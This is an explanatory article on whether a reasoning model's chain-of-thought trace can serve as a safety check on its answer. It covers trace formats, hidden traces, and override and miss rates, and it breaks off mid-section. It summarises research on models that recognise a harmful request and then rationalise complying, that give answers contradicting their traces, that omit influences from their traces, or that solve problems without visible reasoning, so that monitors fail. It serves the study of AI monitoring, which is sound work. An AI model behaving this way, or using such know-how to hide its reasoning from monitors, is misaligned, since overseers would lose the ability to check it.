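# Whether a language model's separate reasoning trace can act as a safety check on its answer

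## How reasoning models separate thinking from the answer

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its thinking before it answers. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and the open models from DeepSeek and Qwen all work this way. The text of the thinking is the model's trace, which many papers call the chain of thought. A special marker ends the trace, and everything after it is the answer, which is either the reply that the user reads or the command that a tool carries out. The markers around the trace are its delimiters, and the boundary is the point where the trace ends and the answer begins.

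Separating the reasoning trace from the answer looks useful for safety. If a model concludes in its trace that it should decline a harmful request, one would expect it to refuse. A person or program reading the trace could then know, before the answer goes out, that it will be safe. How justified that expectation is depends partly on what the delimiter between the trace and the answer is, where it comes from and how it affects the text after it.

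### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that Qwen released in August 2026, has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, a process called autoregressive generation.

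A language model processes its input through many layers to produce an output. At every token position, each layer produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which holds what the model has computed about the text up to that point. Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers, and each hidden state has 5,120 numbers. An operation called attention lets each token draw on information from all the tokens before it, but none after it. The model computes a query for the current token, compares it with a key from each earlier token, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then mixes information from the earlier positions in those proportions. Training determines which earlier tokens get a high weight.

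A language model reads a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. A chat template, a short piece of formatting code, builds that sequence and inserts special tokens to show where each message starts and whose it is. These tokens are entries in the model's vocabulary like any other. For example, the end-of-message marker is token 200007 in the Harmony format, which OpenAI (2025) published for its open gpt-oss models.

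After a first phase of training on large collections of text, a model will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further on conversations, using examples of refusals and rewards for declining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for instance, describes a second model that scores new responses, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. In a chat model without a trace, the reply starts at once, so refusal or compliance has to be settled by the first token. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) cites earlier research in which safety training mostly changed the probabilities of the first few output tokens. A reasoning model may produce hundreds or thousands of tokens before the reply, so the decision could form before the trace, within it, or at the boundary between the trace and the reply.

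### One request from prompt to answer

Suppose a user asks a reasoning model for an email that would trick bank customers into giving up their passwords. The chat template wraps the request in markers and adds another marker to open the assistant's turn. In many models, the template then ends the prompt with the tag that opens the reasoning trace, so the first token the model generates is already inside the trace. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), which compares methods for skipping unnecessary reasoning, reproduces a default template of this kind.

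The model then writes the trace token by token. The trace might contain a statement that the email would serve a fraud, a discussion of whether a version for staff training would be acceptable, and a decision to decline. At some point the closing delimiter becomes a likely next token, and the software samples it. The same layers, with the same weights, then compute the first token of the answer. No second model takes over, and no program checks the conclusion. However, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that runs heading for refusal and runs heading for compliance become easier to tell apart in the hidden states as thinking ends.

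The model's raw output is one continuous string, which software splits into a trace and an answer. Ri and colleagues do this for their experiments by finding the control tokens and cutting there. Serving software, which runs the model and passes on its output, does the same for ordinary users. Qwen's sample code receives the reasoning and the answer in two separate fields and prints each under its own heading. A chat window may then collapse the reasoning into a grey box.

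The model generates the tokens, including the closing delimiter. Software formats the prompt, samples each token from the model's predicted probabilities, splits the output into reasoning and answer, and decides what to show. The software can also insert a delimiter that the model did not generate.

### Formats in open models

DeepSeek trained its model to separate its reasoning from its answer through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives scores and becomes more likely to produce what scored well. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a prompt template with instructions to put the reasoning inside a pair of "think" tags and the answer inside another pair. The model wrote 16 outputs for each question, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The score gave equal weight to a correct final result, which a rule could check, and to putting the reasoning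 inside the tags. The team deliberately left the content of the reasoning unconstrained.

For the released R1, DeepSeek kept the format reward from R1-Zero, the experimental first version, and added reward models for general conversation. The helpfulness model scored only the final part of the response, while the safety model scored the trace and answer together. None of these rewards compared the trace's conclusion with the answer, so a disagreement between them was penalized only if the safety model scored the whole response as unsafe or another reward happened to fall.

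Other models have learned the format by imitation. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied two small models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning existing models on about 800,000 samples from R1. DeepSeek documents no safety training specific to these small models, so both their tags and their refusals appear to come from imitating R1.

Qwen3 combines a thinking mode and a direct mode in one model. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers fine-tuned it on examples with and without thinking, and a short flag in the user or system message selected the mode. If a conversation contained several flags, the last one applied. The examples without thinking kept an empty thinking block, an opening and a closing tag with nothing between them, so that the format stayed the same. This gives developers a reliable way to turn thinking off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026)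 explains that the template then puts the empty block at the start of the assistant's turn, and the model continues with a direct reply.

The Qwen3 team also removed early training examples whose thinking and final summary were inconsistent. Developers rarely mention agreement between the two parts when they describe the format.

The effect of an empty thinking block varies by model. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that handle images and video, compared an empty thought with thinking switched off. For the Qwen3.5 models, the two prompts are identical. For other models, the empty-thought prompt has an addition: Qwen3.8-27B receives a line that sets the reasoning effort, and Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, two open models from Google, receive a thinking flag. These models' accuracy on image and video questions was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with an empty thought than with thinking switched off.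 A model with no visible thinking may therefore still be running in its thinking configuration, which can change its behaviour.

OpenAI's Harmony format uses channels instead of a single pair of tags. The header of each assistant message names one of three channels: analysis for the trace, final for the reply to the user, and commentary mostly for tool calls. In OpenAI's example, the model is asked for the sum of two and two. It first writes an analysis message, in which it notes that this is simple arithmetic. It then ends that message, starts another, writes the name of the final channel and gives the result. The model therefore generates the boundary between trace and answer as a short run of tokens that includes the word "final".

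Two features of Harmony matter for safety. First, OpenAI warns that it did not train the analysis channel to the same safety standards as the final channel, and tells developers not to show the analysis channel to users. A gpt-oss trace can therefore contain harmful material even when the answer is a proper refusal. Second, calls to developer-defined functions go through the commentary channel, but calls to the built-in browser and Python interpreter normally go through the analysis channel. The model can therefore use these tools while it is still thinking, before it writes a final message. A check that runs only when the model moves to the final channel will not catch those actions.

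Developers share no common standard, and conventions keep changing. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) records the differences among a large group of open models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has no chat template and comes instead with a separate prompt encoder that has a thinking mode and a chat mode. GLM-4.6V-Flash's template appends a flag to the user's messages when thinking is off, and Seed-OSS's template states the thinking budget in a separate turn. A test of the boundary between thinking and answer in one model may therefore need to be rebuilt for another.

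### Hidden and summarised traces

Anyone who runs an open model can read every token of its trace, but customers of Anthropic and Google see less. Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation describes responses in which thinking arrives in separate blocks before the text. Any readable text in these blocks is a summary written by a different model, rather than the raw trace, and the model that did the thinking does not receive the summary. On recent Claude models, the summary is off by default, and the block arrives with an empty text field.

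The thinking block always carries a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer sends it back unchanged with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so Claude can continue from its earlier thinking. Where Anthropic has withheld part of the reasoning for safety, a redacted block holds only encrypted data. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the encryption serves both a commercial and a safety purpose because it hinders distillation, the unauthorised use of a model's output to train a competitor that would lack the original's safeguards. On the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the service also checks that the system prompt, the tools and the messages before a returned block are unchanged. If any of these has changed, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed.

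Google's *Gemini thinking* page describes a similar arrangement, in which a "thought" step always includes an encrypted signature. The step can also include a summary if the developer requests one, though the summary may be empty. Developers using Gemini 3 models must return the signatures even at the lowest thinking level, according to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* page. Google Cloud explains elsewhere that this level is as close as possible to no thinking.

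The table sets out what these choices mean for somebody who wants to read the trace.

| Models | Can a developer turn thinking off? | What can the developer read? | What happens to earlier traces? | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes, for each request | The full trace | Stay in the conversation by default | Qwen |
| gpt-oss | Low, medium or high effort; no off setting listed | The full trace | Dropped after a final message, kept during tool use | OpenAI |
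| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No | A summary on request | Stay in the conversation by default | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 series | Lowest setting is minimal or low, depending on the model | A summary on request | Developers who manage the history themselves must resend them | Google |

Software also removes reasoning traces from earlier turns. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, a function in *harmony utils* finds the last message on the final channel and deletes all analysis messages before it. The reasoning behind a refusal may therefore be missing from the model's context in the next turn, although the refusal itself remains.

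Modern agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, may not produce just one trace followed by one answer. Claude can think between tool calls, so a single turn may alternate between thinking and tool calls several times before any text for the user appears. In such a turn, thinking is usually followed by an action rather than an answer, and some steps have no thinking before them. An older mode, described on Anthropic's *Extended thinking* page, made Claude think on every request up to a target number of tokens, but models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject it. Under the adaptive mode that replaced it, Claude may skip thinking on an easy request, and the response then contains no thinking block. Some thinking blocks also contain no reasoning, because several recent Claude models send progress updates to the user as thinking blocks. When summaries are on, a program cannot distinguish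 these updates from summaries of reasoning.

Summaries limit what outside researchers can study, because a summary may keep the main ideas of a trace but omit the sentence in which the model decided to refuse or comply. This is one reason Ri and colleagues and Yamaguchi and colleagues both ran their experiments on open models.

### Learned conventions and enforced barriers

The tags and channels are conventions that a model has learned, not an enforced barrier, which software would apply whatever the model generates. OpenAI's guide illustrates the difference with structured output, such as a shopping list that has to fit a fixed data format. Describing the format in the prompt influences the model but doesn't guarantee that the output will fit. To guarantee that, the developer has to write a grammar and enforce it during sampling, so the software rules out every token that would break the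 format before it picks the next one.

Between trace and answer there is normally no such enforcement. The mathematics of generation makes this plain. Write *x* for the prompt, *r* for the trace, *d* for the closing delimiter and *a* for the answer. The probability of the whole output is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(r,d,a \mid x)=\prod_t p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})\;\cdot\; p(d \mid x, r)\;\cdot\;\prod_t p(a_t \mid x, r, d, a_{<t})$$

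The function *p* is the same throughout, because one network with one set of weights computes all of it. The trace enters the last factor only as a condition. When a trace ends by concluding that the model should decline, a refusal becomes more likely but not certain, because training has associated such traces with refusals. If the network still gives a compliant opening a probability of 10 per cent after such a trace, about one answer in ten will open that way. Common sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, and Qwen recommends drawing only from the 20 most likely, but these settings filter tokens by probability, regardless of what a token would lead to.

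The prompt *x* also appears in the last factor, so while writing the answer, the model can attend directly to the original request, with all its wording and persuasion, as well as to the reasoning about it. The trace therefore differs from a separate reviewer's verdict, which could be the only thing passed on.

Attention lets the model use the trace when it writes the answer, but doesn't ensure that it will. Training shapes how much weight each earlier sentence gets, and nothing in the architecture guarantees a minimum for the trace's conclusion. Attention also works on hidden states, so the trace can pass on information that its words don't express. In some recent models, the answer's access to the trace is less direct than the textbook account suggests. Only 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B use full attention. The other 48 use linear attention, which takes less compute and compresses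 earlier text into a running state of fixed size.

The trace can still substantially influence the answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled new answers from fixed traces and found that the choice of trace affected whether the model refused. Developers can also strengthen the connection through training. Deliberative alignment, for instance, teaches a model to reason over written safety rules in its trace. But the trace only changes how likely each answer is, and the strength of this effect has to be measured for each model.

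A model's distinction between thinking and other text is partly learned. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models internally identify text as thinking more by its style than by its tags.

### Missing, repeated and misplaced delimiters

The closing delimiter is a token that the model has to generate, so the model can fail to produce it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports this failure in evaluations of the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B. On a noticeable share of prompts, the models never closed their thinking and kept reasoning until the context window was full. Without a limit on reasoning, benchmark scores were close to zero because the models never gave an answer. The report gives no definite explanation, but suggests that the smallest models in these families may have had too little reinforcement learning on their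 own outputs, since the larger ones stop much more reliably.

Its remedy was a setting in the serving software that forces a model to stop thinking, in this case after 32,000 tokens. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* had described a similar method. When the thinking reaches a limit set by the user, the software stops it and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must give its solution now, followed by the closing tag. The model then answers from whatever it has written so far. Qwen did not explicitly train this ability and reports that it emerged from mixing the two modes. *S1Arena-MM* cut thoughts at fixed lengths between 0 and 2,048 tokens and appended only the closing marker.

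Forced closing is convenient for limiting computation, but it changes what an observer can infer from the delimiter. A model has usually reached some conclusion before it writes the delimiter itself, whereas the software inserts one whenever the budget runs out. A trace cut off after 128 tokens may end before the model has taken any position on whether to help. Anyone who evaluates refusals at the boundary should record whether the model or the software closed the trace.

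Putting thinking tags in unusual places can also reduce a model's accuracy. *Lucy* (2025), a paper on a small model for web search, tested several arrangements of thinking tags and tool results with Qwen3-4B. The model reached 81.6 per cent accuracy with an ordinary prompt and 82.2 per cent with all tool interactions in one thinking block that stayed open. Accuracy fell to 77.4 per cent when the block contained both calls and results and was then closed, and to 73.8 per cent when it contained only the results. It was lowest, at 63.0 per cent, when each tool call was followed by its own thinking block. In the two worst arrangements, the model sometimes returned an empty string. The task was unrelated to safety, but the results show that a model can behave quite differently when familiar tags appear in an unfamiliar order.

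Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5, with thinking disabled, can occasionally write a tool call as plain text or include internal tags that the software should have removed from the visible output. Such parsing errors affect any program that inspects the trace, since it can inspect only what the parser has put in the reasoning field. If the closing tag is missing, that field may also contain the answer, or the answer field may contain part of the thinking.

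## What the trace would have to do to count as a checkpoint

A closing tag that the model has merely learned to write cannot stop an unsafe answer. The trace works as a checkpoint only if its content keeps such an answer from reaching the user or a tool. That takes four things:

- Detection: the trace reaches a refusal when the request calls for one.
- Carry-over: the answer follows the refusal.
- Causation: the answer depends on the trace and does not merely agree with it.
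- Enforcement: something outside the model acts when detection or carry-over fails.

### Reaching a refusal and following it

Detection requires more than noticing harm. Given the request for an email that would trick bank customers, a model might note in its trace that the email would serve a fraud and then plan it anyway. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that clearly recognise a request as harmful and then rationalise fulfilling it. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), models sometimes mistake an obviously risky request for a harmless one. At other times they recognise the risk, make no excuse for the user, and still supply the harmful material with a warning attached. None of these traces contains a decision to decline, although a search for words such as "illegal" would find plenty of matches.

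Measuring detection therefore requires a strict label. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) had a judge model read each sentence of the trace. A sentence counted as safety-aware only if it recognised the harmful intent and responded by refusing, stopping or turning to something safer. The judge agreed with human labels 95 per cent of the time. Their label for a whole trace is looser, because a trace with no harmful content also counts as safe, even if it never identifies the problem. For a checkpoint, such a trace counts as non-refusing because it contains no decision that the answer could follow or a gate could act on.

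The check also has to let harmless requests through, because a model that ended every trace with a refusal would catch every harmful request but be useless.

Carry-over matters because a correct decision in the trace doesn't prevent harm if the answer ignores it. But a trace and an answer can agree and both be harmful. The training method in *ACTR* (2026) includes a consistency reward, which a model earns when a judge puts its trace and its answer in the same class, so a harmful trace followed by a harmful answer earns the full reward.

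### Depending on the trace

A trace and an answer can agree because the same request shaped both. If the wording of a request makes refusal almost certain from the start, the model will probably refuse in both the trace and the answer, and it might have refused just as firmly after a different trace or none. In that case the trace did not cause the refusal, and there is less reason to expect the trace and answer to agree on unfamiliar requests.

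Whether the answer depends on the trace can be tested by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this measurement, among others. Yamaguchi and colleagues explain their version with a simple case. A request has two possible traces, and every answer sampled after one of them refuses, while every answer sampled after the other complies. Someone who knows only the request can't predict the outcome any better than a coin toss, but the trace determines it. The test can show that the answer depends on the trace, but it can't show that it doesn't. If every trace leads to a refusal, there is no variation to explain, yet the model may still be making its decision during the trace.

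*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) examined transcripts from safety evaluations for reasoning that did not match the answer, and found that most mismatches involved perfunctory or absent reasoning. It suggests that multiple-choice questions lead models to treat the reasoning step as a formality.

Even if the trace causes the answer, an outsider may not be able to read the decision from it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports experiments on four Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models in which monitoring failed even when the model demonstrably needed the trace to reach its answer. A gate can also be useful when the trace doesn't cause the answer, as long as the trace predicts it. Causation matters most for the claim that the trace itself restrains the model.

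### Acting on a failure

Even a well-trained model may sometimes refuse in the trace and comply in the answer. Enforcement means that something other than the model then intervenes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that monitoring prevents harm when it triggers an automated safeguard or a human review. Korbak and colleagues list three responses to a suspicious trace: block the output, replace it with something safer, or examine it more closely. Each works only if the software holds back the answer until the check is complete. In an agent, the software must also hold back each tool call.

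### The override rate and the miss rate

Two probabilities describe how traces and answers go together on harmful requests. The override rate *o* is the chance of an unsafe answer after a refusing trace, and the miss rate *m* is the chance of an unsafe answer after a non-refusing trace:

$$o=P(\text{unsafe answer}\mid\text{refusing trace}),\qquad m=P(\text{unsafe answer}\mid\text{non-refusing trace})$$

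If *q* is the share of harmful requests that get a refusing trace, the overall rate of unsafe answers *u* and the share of unsafe answers that are overrides *s* are:

$$u=q\,o+(1-q)\,m,\qquad s=\frac{q\,o}{u}$$

Here *q* measures detection and *o* measures carry-over failures. Non-refusing traces include those the software cut off before the model reached a conclusion. Responses with no trace need a separate count.

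Safety evaluations usually report something close to *u*, but a low value establishes none of the four conditions. A model could decline nearly everything in its answers without ever reaching a refusal in its traces. It could also override refusals often without raising *u* much. If only 10 of 1,000 traces reach a refusal and 5 of those precede unsafe answers, the override rate is 50 per cent, but these cases add only half a percentage point to *u*. The answers might also be the same whatever the traces contain. Finally, *u* can be low without a gate, so a low value is not evidence that anything would catch a failure.

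In Zhou and colleagues' results, the open model Gemma4-8B gave only two unsafe answers to 313 harmful requests. But its trace and answer received conflicting safety labels on nearly 6 per cent of the requests, so at least 16 safe answers followed traces labelled unsafe. We cannot credit those traces with making the answers safe.

A low *u* may also just mean that the requests were easy. Ri and colleagues chose harder test sets because the models they studied did almost perfectly on the standard ones. On the harder requests, Qwen3-8B complied 87 per cent of the time.

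### An invented example

The figures below are invented to show how the rates work. A model receives 1,000 harmful requests.

| | Safe answers | Unsafe answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing trace | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Non-refusing trace | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All harmful requests | 942 | 58 | 1,000 |

The override rate is 18 out of 900, or 2 per cent. The miss rate is 40 out of 100, or 40 per cent. Overall, 5.8 per cent of answers are unsafe, and overrides account for 18 of those 58, or 31 per cent. (With real counts this small, each rate would need a confidence bound.)

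Suppose a gate replaced the answer with a fixed refusal whenever the trace refused. If it recognised every refusing trace, it would remove all 18 overrides, and the override rate would fall to zero. The other 40 unsafe answers would still go out because their traces don't refuse. The overall rate of unsafe answers would fall from 5.8 to 4.0 per cent.

The gate also blocks some helpful answers. Suppose the model receives 10,000 harmless requests and writes refusing traces for 200 of them, but would still have given helpful answers to 50 of those. The gate would block those 50 answers, which is 0.5 per cent of harmless requests but nearly three helpful answers lost for each unsafe answer stopped. If harmless requests outnumbered harmful ones by a thousand to one instead of ten to one, the gate would block 5,000 helpful answers to stop the same 18 unsafe ones.

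This kind of enforcement fixes only overrides. The gate would have removed all 58 unsafe answers if they had all been overrides, and none if they had all been misses. The overall rate would have been 5.8 per cent either way, so a developer who knew only that figure could not tell whether the gate was worth building. In the example as given, halving the miss rate would prevent 20 unsafe answers, more than the gate does. That would take better detection, or a check that assesses the request or the answer instead of relying on a refusal in the trace.

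### The case for a checkpoint

One argument for relying on the trace is that it gives the model time to reconsider. The model can use that time to identify a disguised fraud or a harmless purpose behind a worrying request. More thinking should then lead to fewer unsafe answers and fewer needless refusals.

Ri and colleagues tested this on four open models by sampling 32 responses to each request with thinking and 32 without, then comparing the majority outcomes. Depending on the model and the type of request, 70 to 97 per cent of requests had the same outcome either way. Where thinking did change the outcome, it improved the handling of harmful or harmless requests at the expense of the other. Three of the models complied more often with both types, and gpt-oss-20B refused both more often. These are fairly small models, and thinking may help larger ones more, but the traces in this test mostly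 didn't do what the argument says a trace could do.

The second argument, that a trace offers readable evidence before the answer is released, is stronger. Korbak and colleagues point out that training often rewards only the final output, so a trace may contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured this by giving open models misleading hints. In 55.4 per cent of the cases where the trace acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer did not mention it. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors do better when they read the trace than when they see only a model's actions. A trace can help in this way even if it is an incomplete record of the model's reasoning.

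The trace must contain the relevant information, but in 11.8 per cent of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged the hint. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes such missing information from text that a reader cannot understand and from a monitor drawing the wrong conclusion from clear text. A better monitor solves only the third problem.

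Korbak and colleagues also separate tasks for which a model needs to think out loud from those where it merely tends to. Long chains of reasoning have to pass through the trace, because the network has no other working memory for them. Deciding whether to write a phishing email hardly takes a long chain of reasoning, so a checkpoint for ordinary refusals depends mostly on the model's tendency to reason in the trace. The range of tasks that require a trace is shrinking. In AISI tests that 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote no steps and still solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for evidence that a model cannot cause a catastrophe without its trace before anyone bases a safety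 argument on reading the trace.

### The independence objection

The main objection is that the same network writes the trace and the answer, so the trace is not an independent check. AIChE's glossary entry *independent protection layer ipl*, a chemical industry standard, defines such a layer as one that can stop an accident without being impaired by the event that started it or by any other layer. A trace fails that standard because the wording of the request, which starts the trouble, can mislead the model both while it thinks and while it answers.

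Some direct evidence suggests that models are poor judges of their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate actions they have just produced as safer than identical actions not attributed to them. A trace normally comes before the answer, so the situation is not quite the same, but a model that drafts a reply in its trace and then approves it is doing nearly the same thing.

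Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much independence is worth. If two checks fail at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their failures have correlation *ρ*, the probability that both fail is:

$$P(\text{both fail})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two checks fail 10 and 5 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together 0.5 per cent of the time. In the worst case, the weaker check fails whenever the better one does, so they fail together 5 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues measured between the text outputs of different models judging the same claims, they fail together about 2.1 per cent of the time. In the invented example, the trace fails to refuse 10 per cent of the time and the answer is unsafe 5.8 per cent of the time. If these failures were independent,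 they would coincide in about 6 of the 1,000 requests, but they coincide in 40.

Some of that overlap results from carry-over. The more closely the answer follows the trace, the less likely it is to correct the trace's mistakes, so a trace that steers the answer cannot also provide an independent check on it. In the example, 60 of the 100 non-refusing traces still led to safe answers, and a model trained to make its answers match its traces might give fewer.

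Having a second model check the trace helps only partly, because models tend to make the same mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more between accurate models and between models that share a developer or a base architecture.

The trace still has some value. The usual method of risk analysis in the US process industry gives no credit to a protection layer that is not independent. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* calls that too pessimistic for a partly dependent layer, just as assuming full independence may be too optimistic. In the example, answers are unsafe 2 per cent of the time after a refusing trace and 40 per cent of the time after a non-refusing one, so the trace is clearly informative. The example doesn't show how much of that gap the trace causes, because the requests that draw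 a refusing trace may be the ones that are easiest to refuse.

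## How often the trace and the answer disagree

In published tests with harmful requests, the trace and the answer conflict in between zero and more than a quarter of responses. Overrides, in which an unsafe answer follows a refusing trace, appear to be a minority of these conflicts. Most of the figures also include the opposite case or compare averages across many responses, so few of them can be used as an override rate.

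### Contradictory labels

Zhou and colleagues label the trace and the answer of each response separately and count the responses in which the labels conflict. They call this share the deceptive safety alignment rate, or DSAR. As explained earlier, a trace counts as safe if it has either a refusing sentence or no harmful content. Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies text by safety, checks the trace for harmful content and also labels the answer. With *r* = 1 for a safe trace and *s* = 1 for a safe answer:

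$$\text{DSAR}=P(r\neq s)=P(r=0,\,s=1)+P(r=1,\,s=0)$$

The metric doesn't justify the word "deceptive", because conflicting labels on the trace and the answer don't show an intention to mislead. The rate also includes cases where the model leans towards helping and then decides against it.

The test covered five open models under ordinary prompting, using all 313 harmful requests from the StrongReject benchmark and 500 from the SafeChain collection. Three of the models are DeepSeek distillations, which learned to reason by imitating R1.

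| Model | StrongReject: unsafe answers | StrongReject: contradictions | SafeChain: unsafe answers | SafeChain: contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0% | 0% | 9.0% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek distillation, Qwen3 8B | 0.6% | 2.6% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemma4-8B | 0.6% | 5.8% | 27.6% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek distillation, Llama 8B | 47.0% | 23.6% | 42.8% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek distillation, Qwen2 14B | 39.0% | 26.2% | 36.0% | 20.2% |

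How often the trace and answer disagree depends on the requests as well as the model. Gemma4-8B's trace and answer disagree about three and a half times as often on SafeChain as on StrongReject. A model that refuses nearly everything, in both trace and answer, has few opportunities to contradict itself, and the three models with low rates on StrongReject gave at most two unsafe answers each. A result of zero in 313 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 per cent. Deliberate attacks on the trace raised the rate in nine of the ten comparisons, so the rate can exceed these figures.

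### Which way the contradictions run

The two terms in the formula have very different consequences for a checkpoint. The first covers unsafe traces with safe answers. The second covers safe traces with unsafe answers, including overrides. Zhou and colleagues call the first case more prevalent, but their main results pool the two. They also report the share of traces with a refusing sentence, but readers can't use it to work out the split because it leaves out traces that count as safe merely for containing nothing harmful.

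An override requires an unsafe answer, so a model can't have had more overrides than unsafe answers. On StrongReject, gpt-oss-20B can therefore have had no overrides, and Gemma4-8B and the Qwen3 8B distillation can have had no more than two each. Most of these three models' contradictions must be safe answers after unsafe traces.

For the 14B distillation, there is a direct count in the paper's appendix. To check their judges against people, Zhou and colleagues took 100 of this model's responses to StrongReject. The automated labels put 13 of them in the group with an unsafe trace and a safe answer, and 5 in the group with a safe trace and an unsafe answer. The other 82 were consistent. Since 24 answers were unsafe in total, the remaining numbers follow:

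| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trace | 63 | 5 | 68 |
| Unsafe trace | 13 | 19 | 32 |
| All responses | 76 | 24 | 100 |

An unsafe answer followed 7 per cent of the safe traces and 59 per cent of the unsafe ones. If the trace and answer labels were unrelated, about 41 of the 100 responses would contain a contradiction, but only 18 did. So even in the model with the highest contradiction rate on StrongReject, the trace substantially helps predict whether the answer will be safe. Of the 24 unsafe answers, 19 followed unsafe traces.

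At most five cases were overrides on these labels, and some of those may have been misses. Ten of the 68 safe traces contained no refusing sentence, and an unsafe answer after one of those would be a miss. A trace also counts as safe if the model writes one refusing sentence and then changes its mind, and an unsafe answer after that would also be a miss. If all five cases were overrides, they would be about 9 per cent of the 58 traces with a refusing sentence and about a fifth of the unsafe answers.

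The sample is small, and five in 100 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent. The sample also had a higher share of safe answers than the full run (76 per cent against 61) and a lower share of contradictions (18 per cent against 26), so the split could well be different in the rest of the responses.

### Comparing overall safety rates

An earlier study, by a different group from DSAR's, compared how often traces and answers were safe on average. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and a 70B distillation of it. GPT-4o judged traces and answers by the same criterion, counting a text as safe only if it contained no information that helps with the harmful request.

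Traces were less safe than answers in every comparison. On AirBench, a set of 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies, 51.6 per cent of R1's answers were safe, compared with 48.5 per cent of its traces. On 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, the figures were 7.4 and 4.8 per cent. The gap was widest on 500 tests of whether a model would misuse a code interpreter, where 49.6 per cent of answers and 38.9 per cent of traces were safe. For the 70B distillation, the gaps on the same three sets were 2 to 8 percentage points.

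This kind of gap is the share of responses with an unsafe trace and a safe answer, minus the share with a safe trace and an unsafe answer. It can therefore be much smaller than the total share of responses in which the trace and answer disagree. R1's gap of 3.1 points on AirBench could mean 3.1 per cent in the first direction and none in the second, or 13.1 per cent and 10 per cent. Among the 100 responses from the 14B distillation, the gap was 8 points, but 18 responses contained a contradiction. The R1 figures do show that unsafe traces with safe answers are more common than the reverse, as the DSAR results also suggest.

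Length may also explain some of the gap. Traces tend to be long, and when a single helpful detail is enough to make a text unsafe, a longer text is more likely to contain one.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues also read the responses and describe two main patterns behind the gap. In the first, the model works through harmful material and reaches a refusal only at the end. When R1 was asked how to break into an international organisation's network, its trace covered several methods of attack before it concluded that it could not help. In the second, the model identifies the risk early and looks for a legitimate version of the request, mentioning some general information on the way. When a user wanted to get copied articles past plagiarism checkers, the model considered honest paraphrasing and citation instead. Zhou, Liu and colleagues consider the second pattern less serious, and the trace and answer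 hardly disagree in such responses.

The network example also shows that whether a trace and its answer disagree can depend on how a safe trace is defined. This study labels the trace unsafe because it contains attack methods, so it counts the response as a contradiction. DSAR would label the trace safe because the model decides in it to decline, and the response would then be consistent. The DSAR label is more useful for a safety check here, since the trace reached a refusal and the answer followed it.

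Zhou, Liu and colleagues report that the R1 models usually refused a query if they had classified it as unsafe in the trace, and usually did not refuse it otherwise. That would imply that the models seldom override the trace in their answers, but often fail to flag unsafe queries in the trace. However, the researchers do not give a count.

The technical report *K2-V2* (2025), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, makes a similar comparison for an open 70B model. The team wanted to find out whether safety training shapes the model's reasoning or mainly filters its responses. They ran the model on 72 safety datasets and compared the rate of harmful traces with the rate of harmful responses for each dataset. The gap between the two rates varied considerably between datasets. Because this measurement compares rates, it cannot separate overrides from recoveries,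 which is also a limitation of the R1 figures.

### Whether answers recover from harmful reasoning

Two other studies suggest that models are not good at correcting themselves at the last moment, even if safe answers often follow unsafe traces.

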